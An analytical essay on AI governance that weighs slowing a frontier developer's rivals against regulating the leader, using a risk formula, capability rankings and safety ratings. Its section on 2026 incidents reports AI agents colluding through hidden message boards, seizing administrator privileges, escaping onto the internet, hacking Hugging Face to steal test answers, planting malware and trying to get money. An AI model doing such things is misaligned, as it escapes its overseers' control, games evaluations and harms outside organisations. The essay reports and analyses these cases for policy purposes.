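# Slowing an AI leader's rivals or regulating the leader: judging which restraint lowers risk

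## The argument that rivals must be slowed because they would be worse

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies or state projects that build AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The leader, or frontrunner, is the one with the most capable models at a given time by some stated measure, and the rest are its rivals. The lead is the number of months the nearest rival would need to reach what the leader can do now.

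Many leaders of AI companies, and many of their critics, think that AI much more capable than today's could end in disaster, because people might lose control of it or whoever controls it might use it to take power. They also tend to think that some developers would handle it worse than others, which easily leads to the question of whom to hold back. A government can refuse a developer the chips it needs, or make it pass tests before it releases a model. A developer can keep its research and models from competitors, or accept limits on its own work.

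People who argue about "slowing the field" often don't say whether they mean slowing everyone but the leader, which makes the leader more likely to finish first, or slowing everyone, which delays the finish but leaves the order roughly unchanged. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) defines its subject as slowing the whole field, whether through less AI progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, or a halt to some kinds of work until researchers can be confident that work is safe. Yet its list of practical means also includes laboratories publishing less in order to slow down other laboratories, which is a restraint on rivals and needs a different defence.

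### The premises

The usual defence goes like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, or in what they would do with the power.
3. Whoever gets there first has a large influence on how things turn out.
4. So it is worth holding back the developers who would do worse, and those are the leader's rivals.

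A common version of this argument applies to any pressure on AI companies. Grace cites the blogger Scott Alexander for the claim that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, "and the reckless ones will get there first". Applied to countries, the argument is that if the United States slows down, somebody with worse values will decide the future.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the rivals would be worse. Powerful AI may be coming, developers may differ, and it may matter who gets there first, but none of this gives a reason to think that the developers who are behind are the worse ones. That requires a separate judgement about particular companies, and the leader is often the one making it.

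The counterargument is that the leader should face limits at least as tight as anyone's. Other things being equal, the leader is the most likely to arrive first, so its carelessness matters more than any one rival's. It also benefits when others slow down, which makes its opinion of its rivals poor evidence. The three premises above don't settle whom to restrain, because if the leader is the worse developer, they support holding it back and leaving its rivals alone.

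A milder form of the counterargument doesn't depend on the leader being worse. If the person deciding can't tell who is worse, restraining rivals is a bet on the leader with no information to support it.

### Founders who thought the frontrunner was worse

Three of the main American AI developers were founded partly on this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's private correspondence is public because Elon Musk, who helped found the company, later sued it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He gave no reason in the email to think Google would be worse.

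In February 2016, Musk wrote to OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a victory by DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that looked strongest at the time, would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was perhaps not above 50 per cent but would probably pass 10 per cent. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that Musk told a jury ten years later that he had found Google's co-founder Larry Page not "sufficiently caring about AI safety", and that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit as a counterpoint to Google. His testimony should be discounted somewhat because he was the one suing, but it is consistent with his 2016 emails, which he did not write for a court.

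OpenAI's founders wanted a well-meaning institution to lead in AI, but they also wanted nobody to lead, and the two aims were hard to reconcile. OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015 described the need for a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a magazine that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check, and Musk wrote the next month that no single company or person should control AI. By July 2017 the wish to lead was the stronger of the two, at least in the plans of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted the best AI results each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

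In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that giving away AI research would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as powerful AI came nearer, and Musk replied "Yup".

Within two years of OpenAI's founding, two of its founders turned this argument against a third. In 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a company that could raise large sums, and Musk wanted initial control of it. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area). They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that for the same reason it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could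 become the dictator. Nine minutes later Musk answered that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018, shortly after telling the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google.

Anthropic came next, in 2021. All seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Vox reported in July 2023 that they said they had left to build a company that put safety first from the start. One of them, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, had been a team lead for AI safety at OpenAI, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, writes that Amodei left because he thought OpenAI took the dangers too lightly. Frazier also quotes Anthropic, which calls its position a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers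 at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

The "if" matters because someone who thinks the world could stop or delay powerful AI has no reason to take the bet. The statement also doesn't mention slowing anyone. It is an argument for being at the frontier, and the case for restraining rivals must also claim that holding them back is fair and would work. People at Anthropic had another reason for building frontier models, unrelated to rivals being worse. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that experiments on the most advanced models were the major bottleneck for safety research. The reporter wrote that it could seem more than a little self-serving for a company to need billions of dollars to do safety research.

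xAI's founding is less well documented. The March 2023 date and the description of xAI as an OpenAI competitor come from a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. By then Musk had fallen out with Google over Page's attitude to safety and with OpenAI over control. The dispute with OpenAI led to the lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit.

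Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was a follower's attempt to restrain a company that called itself the leading AI research laboratory. He argued that the people running it had proved unfit, and OpenAI replied that he wanted to squash a rival of his own company, xAI. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, which left open who was right. Musk said he would appeal. The case suggests that followers, as well as leaders, can have an interest in calling a competitor dangerous.

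By July 2026 the frontrunner had changed again. Zimmermann's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports Musk's view that no other company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* the same month that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI but had ended up speeding the race, with Anthropic's split from OpenAI as part of the evidence. It also reports his opinion that Anthropic's founders had lost trust in Altman and that Amodei is a principled person. Musk also suggested that leading developers get a week or two to examine each other's models before launch. That rule would bind them all equally and use rivals as the inspectors.

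Musk's admission carries some weight because it goes against his own interest. But it is one man's hindsight, and we can't infer from it how fast AI would have moved if Google had kept the field to itself. The record shows only that in each case people judged the frontrunner of the day to be worse and responded by starting another competitor. This differs from slowing the frontrunner, though both aim to change who arrives first. Adding a competitor may also change how much care all of them take.

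### Grace's reply to "they will build it anyway"

These stories rely heavily on the premise that powerful AI is inevitable, which Musk now holds more firmly than ever. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he thinks there is no point in trying to stop or slow superintelligent AI because it can't be done.

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, attacked the premise in December 2022. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without thought, yet met equally daunting technical problems with enthusiasm. She pointed to valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including human cloning, nuclear energy and a good deal of medicine. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed some 500,000 people a year.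 Commercial incentives can also be weak even where nobody objects to a technology. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases show that a technology can be feasible and profitable and still not be built soon. It is harder to say how far they carry over to AI. None of the developers of a strep vaccine believed that the first to finish might control the future, and OpenAI alone was valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial. Grace's better point, and I think the more lasting one, is that a delay doesn't need to be permanent or stop every project to be worth having.

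She also asked whether developers are really in an arms race, and used three small games to show that it depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race" any building destroys everything, so both players lose ten. In the "safety-or-suicide race" that happens with a chance of 50 per cent. Her rules give one player these average payoffs:

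| Game | Only I build | Both build | Only the other builds | Nobody builds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arms race | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does, and in the suicide race it never is. In the mixed game, the best move is to copy the other player: build if they build (−6 beats −10) and hold off if they hold off (0 beats −1). With these payoffs, the arms race becomes the mixed game once the chance of doom passes 45 per cent, and the mixed game becomes the suicide race at 90 per cent. Grace made up the payoffs, as she says, and the loss from real extinction is far more than ten times the loss from building, so the thresholds don't apply outside the game. The games are still useful for showing that "they will build it, so we must" is sound in some of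 these situations and plainly wrong in others.

One of her spreadsheet models deals more directly with rivals who are worse. In it, your opponent puts everything into speed and nothing into safety, and has somewhat worse plans for the world than you do. Investing fully in safety would cut your chance of arriving first from 50 per cent to zero, but half of your safety work would carry over to the opponent. AI that nobody has made safe has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre order. The best choice in the model is to put everything into safety and lose, because a worse opponent with half of the safety problem solved is less dangerous than you are with none of it solved. This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the safety work carries over, since a rival who ignores your research gets no safer from it.

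Grace ended up only tentatively in favour of slowing AI. She was surer that her readers should stop ruling it out.

### A formula for the risk

It helps to write the disagreement down in numbers. Suppose that some developer will eventually "arrive", meaning that it builds AI powerful enough for a mistake or an abuse to be a disaster. Let p be the chance that the present leader arrives first, rL the chance of disaster if it does, and rF the chance of disaster if one of the rivals, the followers, arrives first. The total risk R is then

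**R = p × rL + (1 − p) × rF**

If the leader is the worse developer, with p = 0.6, rL = 0.30 and rF = 0.20, then the leader's part is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, the rivals' part is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and R = 0.26. These numbers, and all those that build on them in later sections, are illustrative. Nobody has measured such quantities, and reasonable people could disagree about every one. A worse leader is a useful starting point because advocates of slowing the rivals tend to leave that case out.

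The same formula in another form shows the reversal:

**R = rF + p × (rL − rF)**

Slowing the rivals raises p. If the leader is worse, the bracket is positive and R rises, in this example by a tenth of a percentage point for each percentage point added to p. If the leader is safer, say with rL = 0.20 and rF = 0.30, the bracket is negative and slowing the rivals lowers R from its starting value of 0.24. If the two are equally dangerous, R is the same whoever is first.

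A selection effect is a change in risk that comes from changing who is likely to arrive first. So far rL and rF have stayed fixed, but they can change too. A developer with competitors close behind may test less, and one with a comfortable lead may test more or may grow complacent. This incentive effect can outweigh or cancel the selection effect. Grace's spreadsheet includes a third possibility, that one developer's safety work makes the other safer. Also, rF is an average over all the rivals, weighted by how likely each is to be the first of them, so a measure that slows only the most reckless rival lowers rF and raises p.

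R does not include the benefits of AI, so delaying a cure does not count against a restraint. It is also the same whether a disaster happens next year or in twenty years, although Grace argues that even one extra year has value, because safety research continues and both politics and public opinion can shift. Finally, R leaves out harms that come before anyone "arrives", such as lost jobs or damage to users' mental health.

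The assumption most likely to mislead is that only the first developer to arrive matters. If that developer can't or won't stop the others, they will arrive too, and each arrival is another chance for things to go wrong. Suppose the leader and one rival both arrive, their risks are independent, and either can cause the disaster. The total risk is then 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44, whatever the value of p. In that case, a restraint that only changes the order of arrival doesn't lower the risk.

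## Establishing who leads and by how much

Estimating p, the chance that the present leader arrives first, requires knowing who leads and by how much. Both answers depend on the measure. In late November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a model that came first on at least one test.

It helps to choose the measure before looking at the ranking, because almost any large developer can find a test that it wins. The measure should fit the danger in question. If the worry is losing control of an AI, skill at long technical tasks without supervision matters far more than which chatbot people enjoy most.

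### What each measure captures

A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its ECI. The ECI scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' ECIs is meaningful. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, so a model's ECI can later shift by a few points.

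Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-point gap equals about six months of progress. But the index is too imprecise to rank close competitors reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1 in March 2025 with a score of 144.6 against 142.7, a gap of about seven weeks. Epoch's 90 per cent range for the Gemini model ran from 142.6 to 147.3, so o1 may still have been its equal.

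Task length is easier to interpret. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the longest tasks an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Globaia, the best result had reached about 17 hours by April 2026 and had been doubling every 129 days. At that rate, a model that can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's is a little over four months ahead. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure is now weakest for the models competing for first place.

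Computing power is an input, so it is better evidence of who will lead later than of who leads now. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models come first on many tests, are missing from that list because they rent much of their computing power. Spending also doesn't measure the size of a lead. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times the yearly average of Alibaba's three-year plan, yet Chan put the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind. He attributed this partly to Chinese developers using their chips more efficiently and training on the outputs of American models (distillation).

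Revenue shows what customers value today and who can pay for the next model. As a measure of who leads, it favours companies that sell access over companies that give their models away. Chan notes that American developers earn far more from their models, while Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A company may also earn less than its technology would allow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an obvious interest in making this claim, and outsiders would find it hard to check how much Anthropic gave up.

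### The standing at the start of December 2026

All three of these American developers released flagship models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. Globaia lists Fable 5.2 as the ECI record holder at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. But Globaia's latest dated entries are from 10 November, so the record may not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

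Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, publishes another combined index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by one point, and six different models each came first on at least one of the index's nine tests. A month later Fable 5.2 led, but only at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model do the most computing on each task. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models all tied at 62 at a lower setting. Effort can matter more than the choice of company. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much.

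Results from user votes and individual tests are more mixed. On Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google led the overall ranking and Anthropic led the website design ranking, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google was ahead on a test of business workflows and Anthropic was ahead on scientific research. OpenAI claims first place on a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

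| Measure | First | Best from another company | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| Arena, all uses, 23–29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Muse Wonder (Meta), 1512 | IT之家 |
| Arena, website design, same week | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1769 | IT之家 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.4% | Hindustan Times |
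| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | Claude Mythos 5.2, 74.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | Hindustan Times |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2, 5.5 points lower | IBTimes UK |

Arena deserves the least weight here. Its scores measure what people like, and Fable 5.2 came eighth overall, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model that Fable easily beats on hard tasks. The differences are also small: by the usual formula, Gemini 4 Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 means voters would prefer Carbon about 54% of the time.

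Anthropic probably leads among released models, since both combined indices put it ahead. Its lead over OpenAI and Google looks more like weeks than months, and one new release could end it.

### How often the lead changes, and how far behind the followers are

Short leads have become normal. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest run, by o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes in first place between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

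Those figures are for single models. Companies stay in the lead somewhat longer, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading company from March 2023 to November 2026. After GPT-4's long run ended, companies held the lead for an average of a little under three months at a time.

The gap to China is wider. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a separate measure, because although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are not open. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about seven points.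 The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's figure, the gap could be closer to eight months than four. The comparison could overstate the gap, because testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance. But Artificial Analysis saw something similar in October, when it replaced several tests and moved most of its index to private questions or hidden answers. The change of tests alone widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from three points to 12.

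A lag also differs from a lead. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measures lag by finding the earliest date on which a closed model had reached an open model's score. In June 2026 this gave a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with a score of 51. The best closed model then scored 60, and the method doesn't estimate how long GLM's developer would need to reach that score. Similarly, Epoch's eight-point gap would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year, although the open models were only four months behind by date. Anyone who plans to rely on a lead should use the forward-looking number and check whether the follower is improving at the assumed pace.

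### Models that outsiders cannot test

Rankings mostly cover the models that companies choose to release or show to testers, and the public may not have access to even these. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 came first on an office-work test run by Artificial Analysis, well ahead of the runner-up, but according to the report of the results, nobody could use it at the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underneath, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves. Tests of Fable in those fields may therefore understate what Anthropic's models can do.

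The larger problem is that a company may use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. Suppose, in an invented example, that company A releases its models at once and its newest scores 170 on the ECI. Company B's public model scores 168, but B also has an internal model that is six months further along. At 14 points a year, that model would score 175. B would be ahead by five points, or about four months, while every public ranking put A first. Because public leads last only weeks, a release delay of a few months is enough to reverse the order of the two companies.

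From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic with rare access to internal data, staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated a larger speed-up than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. At 29 points a year, a six-month delay would hide more than 14 points of progress.

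Even with this access, METR did not settle who had been ahead a year earlier. When it added other companies' models to the trend, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Perhaps Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and some of its gains were catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 too low. Outsiders can't judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

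Amodei proposes that every company give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do so. This could help a government compare several companies' internal models, provided the evaluators use the same tests and can report the results to the government confidentially. A public ranking would reveal some of what the companies want to protect.

### What this means for a rule

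It makes more sense for a law to cover every developer that has been within some distance of the frontier over the past year, counting internal models, than to name one company as the leader. A law that names the leader could be out of date within a few months. Binding whichever company is first on a given day would be worse, since the duties might move between companies every few months and a company could escape them by holding back a release.

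Legislators also need to choose carefully how far below the top score a rule should reach. On Artificial Analysis's October index, a rule covering developers within five points of the top would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, and extending it to eight points would add Google. Under the previous version of the index, five points would also have covered the developer of the best open-weight model. A legislature that sets the distance in points therefore has to say who may change the tests. Alternatively, it could set the distance in months and let an agency convert it to points.

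Short leads also weaken arguments for protecting the leader. Some people who want to slow only the rivals assume that the leader would use its extra time for safety work. An American company may lead Chinese developers by about seven months, but its lead over other American companies is far smaller. If it paused development for three months to fix a safety problem, a domestic competitor could well be ahead when it resumed.

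In the numerical example with the worse leader, p was 0.6 and R was 0.26. If arrival is years away and three companies keep trading first place, today's leader may have only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of arriving first. With p = 0.35 and the other numbers unchanged, R falls to 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.235. It then matters less which company leads now and more how dangerous each of the three would be.

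The main objection is that small leads may not stay small. If AI has doubled the pace of AI research, a three-month lead now contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. If each gain also speeds up the next, the leader could pull away from everyone, and p would rise. METR's findings fit this feedback loop and a one-time jump equally well. Until there is evidence to distinguish the two, a judgement that depends on p should be tested with both a low and a high value of p.

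One sign that a ranking is unsafe to use is that first place changes under a different but equally reasonable test. Another is that the lead was inferred from release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, but that gap reflects when two companies chose to release their models and is weak evidence of when either had the technology. The dates themselves can also be unreliable. TecAdmin lists 10 November as the release date for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Anthropic's comparison table for its own release on 9 November includes a score for Gemini 4 Carbon.

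Companies' own comparisons need careful checking. OpenAI claimed that its model Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK found that the two models had run at different effort settings. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a substitute model. When a lead depends on details like these, it is safer to treat the top two or three developers as joint leaders and check whether the case for the restraint still holds.

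## Judging which developer is worse

Estimating R also requires rL, the chance of disaster if the leader arrives first, and rF, the chance if one of its rivals does. People have to judge these from what they can see of each developer, and two people who both call a company worse often mean different things.

### Five meanings of "worse"

A developer may be worse than its rivals because it has weaker safety practices, meaning it tests its models less thoroughly or keeps less control over them. It may have weaker security, so a spy or a criminal could steal a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. It may be less accountable, if nobody can overrule its leader. Its leader may have worse intentions for the power that AI would bring. The developer may also answer to an authoritarian state, which can demand the model even if the developer objects.

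Which of these matters most depends on the disaster. Weak practice makes it more likely that people lose control of an AI, while bad intentions or unaccountable control make it more likely that somebody uses one to take power. Weak security at the leader undermines the case for slowing its rivals, because a rival that steals the leader's model doesn't need to catch up.

A company can be better in one sense and worse in another. Anthropic came first in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. The same reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its model without limits, and lost the contract. One observer could take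 the refusal as evidence of good intentions, while another could point to Amodei's admission, when journalists asked about such a strike, that he did not know how the military had used the system.

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its safety practice. On the index, where the top grade is worth 4.3, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87, above the American xAI (0.65) and the French Mistral (0.33). Somebody whose main fear is a dictatorship with powerful AI could still prefer xAI to Z.ai. Democratic governments give orders to developers too. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. But democracies and dictatorships differ in how far courts, voters and the press can push back, and the index does not grade that.

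### Frameworks and ratings

Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies with conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight with conditions for halting its development. xAI's policy is only in the first group. These counts don't measure how firm the conditions are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have policies in both groups, yet the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

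SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades the content of developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. On SaferAI's scale, a framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent for exemplary measures (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). A company that copied the best practice of every peer would still score only about half of the total. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 22 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. The rating therefore mostly compares promises, and a developer can have good practices it never promised or break the promises it made.

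System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are closer to actual practice. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It also reports a worrying trend in tests where staff told the model to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. A company that left out worrying findings like this would look safer when the cards were compared.

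The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score. Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

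The index's main weakness is that it rewards disclosure. The institute relies mostly on public information, can't verify what companies claim, and admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent each company a survey, and the five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but the same pattern could appear if companies lost marks for not answering. They do lose some, because answering the survey is one of the indicators.

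Small differences in score can also change a developer's grade or rank. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and its score fell by only 0.03 when its grade later dropped from C+ to C. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in the December edition. xAI's later fall from fourth to seventh was more substantial, since its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, although it also stopped answering the survey in the later edition.

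The institute weights all domains equally, which obscures the one that matters most for losing control of AI. That domain is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very capable systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in it. Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect the year's most serious known incident, which happened a month later.

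Mistral, whose models anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its model. But people can also remove a model's safeguards by modifying it, and it is fair to grade companies on that risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to the December edition by listing their safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

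An older rating shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, put Anthropic first overall with 27 per cent, ahead of DeepMind with 21 and OpenAI with 17. But DeepMind came first on three of the seven criteria: preventing AI from scheming against its developer, preparing for extreme security, and planning. No company scored above 5 per cent on security. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to assess how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The evidence is therefore thinnest on security, which is among the most important of the five meanings to anyone relying on a lead.

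Agreement between these ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for its index, so an error in either could appear there too.

### The incidents of 2026

Incidents are evidence of how well a developer's precautions work in practice. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, the trouble at OpenAI began in May 2026, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and it tried to ask other models for it. Agents in separate tests of hacking skill were soon leaving each other messages and helping each other, and OpenAI's staff didn't notice. On 4 July a change the agents had made caused an outage, which led OpenAI to discover that they had gained administrator privileges on internal systems. OpenAI revoked the privileges, patched the system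 and continued training. Days later the agents built another message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Its researchers described the earlier messaging at a conference on 5 August. OpenAI also brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers have since found further incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about but did not disclose.

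OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organisations, starting as early as April. One of the models placed malware in a repository of shared software and also made an unauthorised attempt to get at money.

Which company did worse depends on the criterion. Anthropic looked for incidents and reported what it found, while OpenAI disclosed its incident only after the victim had. But Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest breach, and OpenAI realised within days that its models had escaped onto the internet. OpenAI's incident was larger, involving more than 1,000 agents, and it recurred after the company thought it had fixed the problem. That recurrence is probably the strongest evidence against OpenAI, because it reflects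 how the company responded to a warning and doesn't depend on how many incidents anyone found.

The Center for AI Safety reported no such escapes at Google or Meta. That is weak evidence in their favour, since Anthropic's record would have looked just as good in June. The problems recorded at those two companies are different. In grading Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to Character.ai, a chatbot company, and in grading Meta they cited a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. These cases matter, but they are little help in judging whether either company could contain a model that tried to escape.

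A raw count of incidents favours companies that look least or publish least. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year. One finds eight and publishes all of them, and the other finds four and publishes one. The first will look eight times as dangerous. The same problem affects evidence about theft. *AI #190*, by thezvi, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug. This shows that OpenAI has a spying problem, but a company with no such case may have spies it hasn't caught. A better comparison would account for how hard each developer searched, how long each breach went unnoticed, and whether it happened again.

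### Who is judging

Many of the people who know frontier developers best work for one of them, so they have a stake in how the public ranks the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a main reason to slow down. He warns against dismissing it as one company's failure and admits to similar incidents at Anthropic. This makes him more believable than a rival who only attacked OpenAI. But he also calls Anthropic's incidents less severe, and his first proposal, to give evaluators employee-like access, is something Anthropic had just promised to do.

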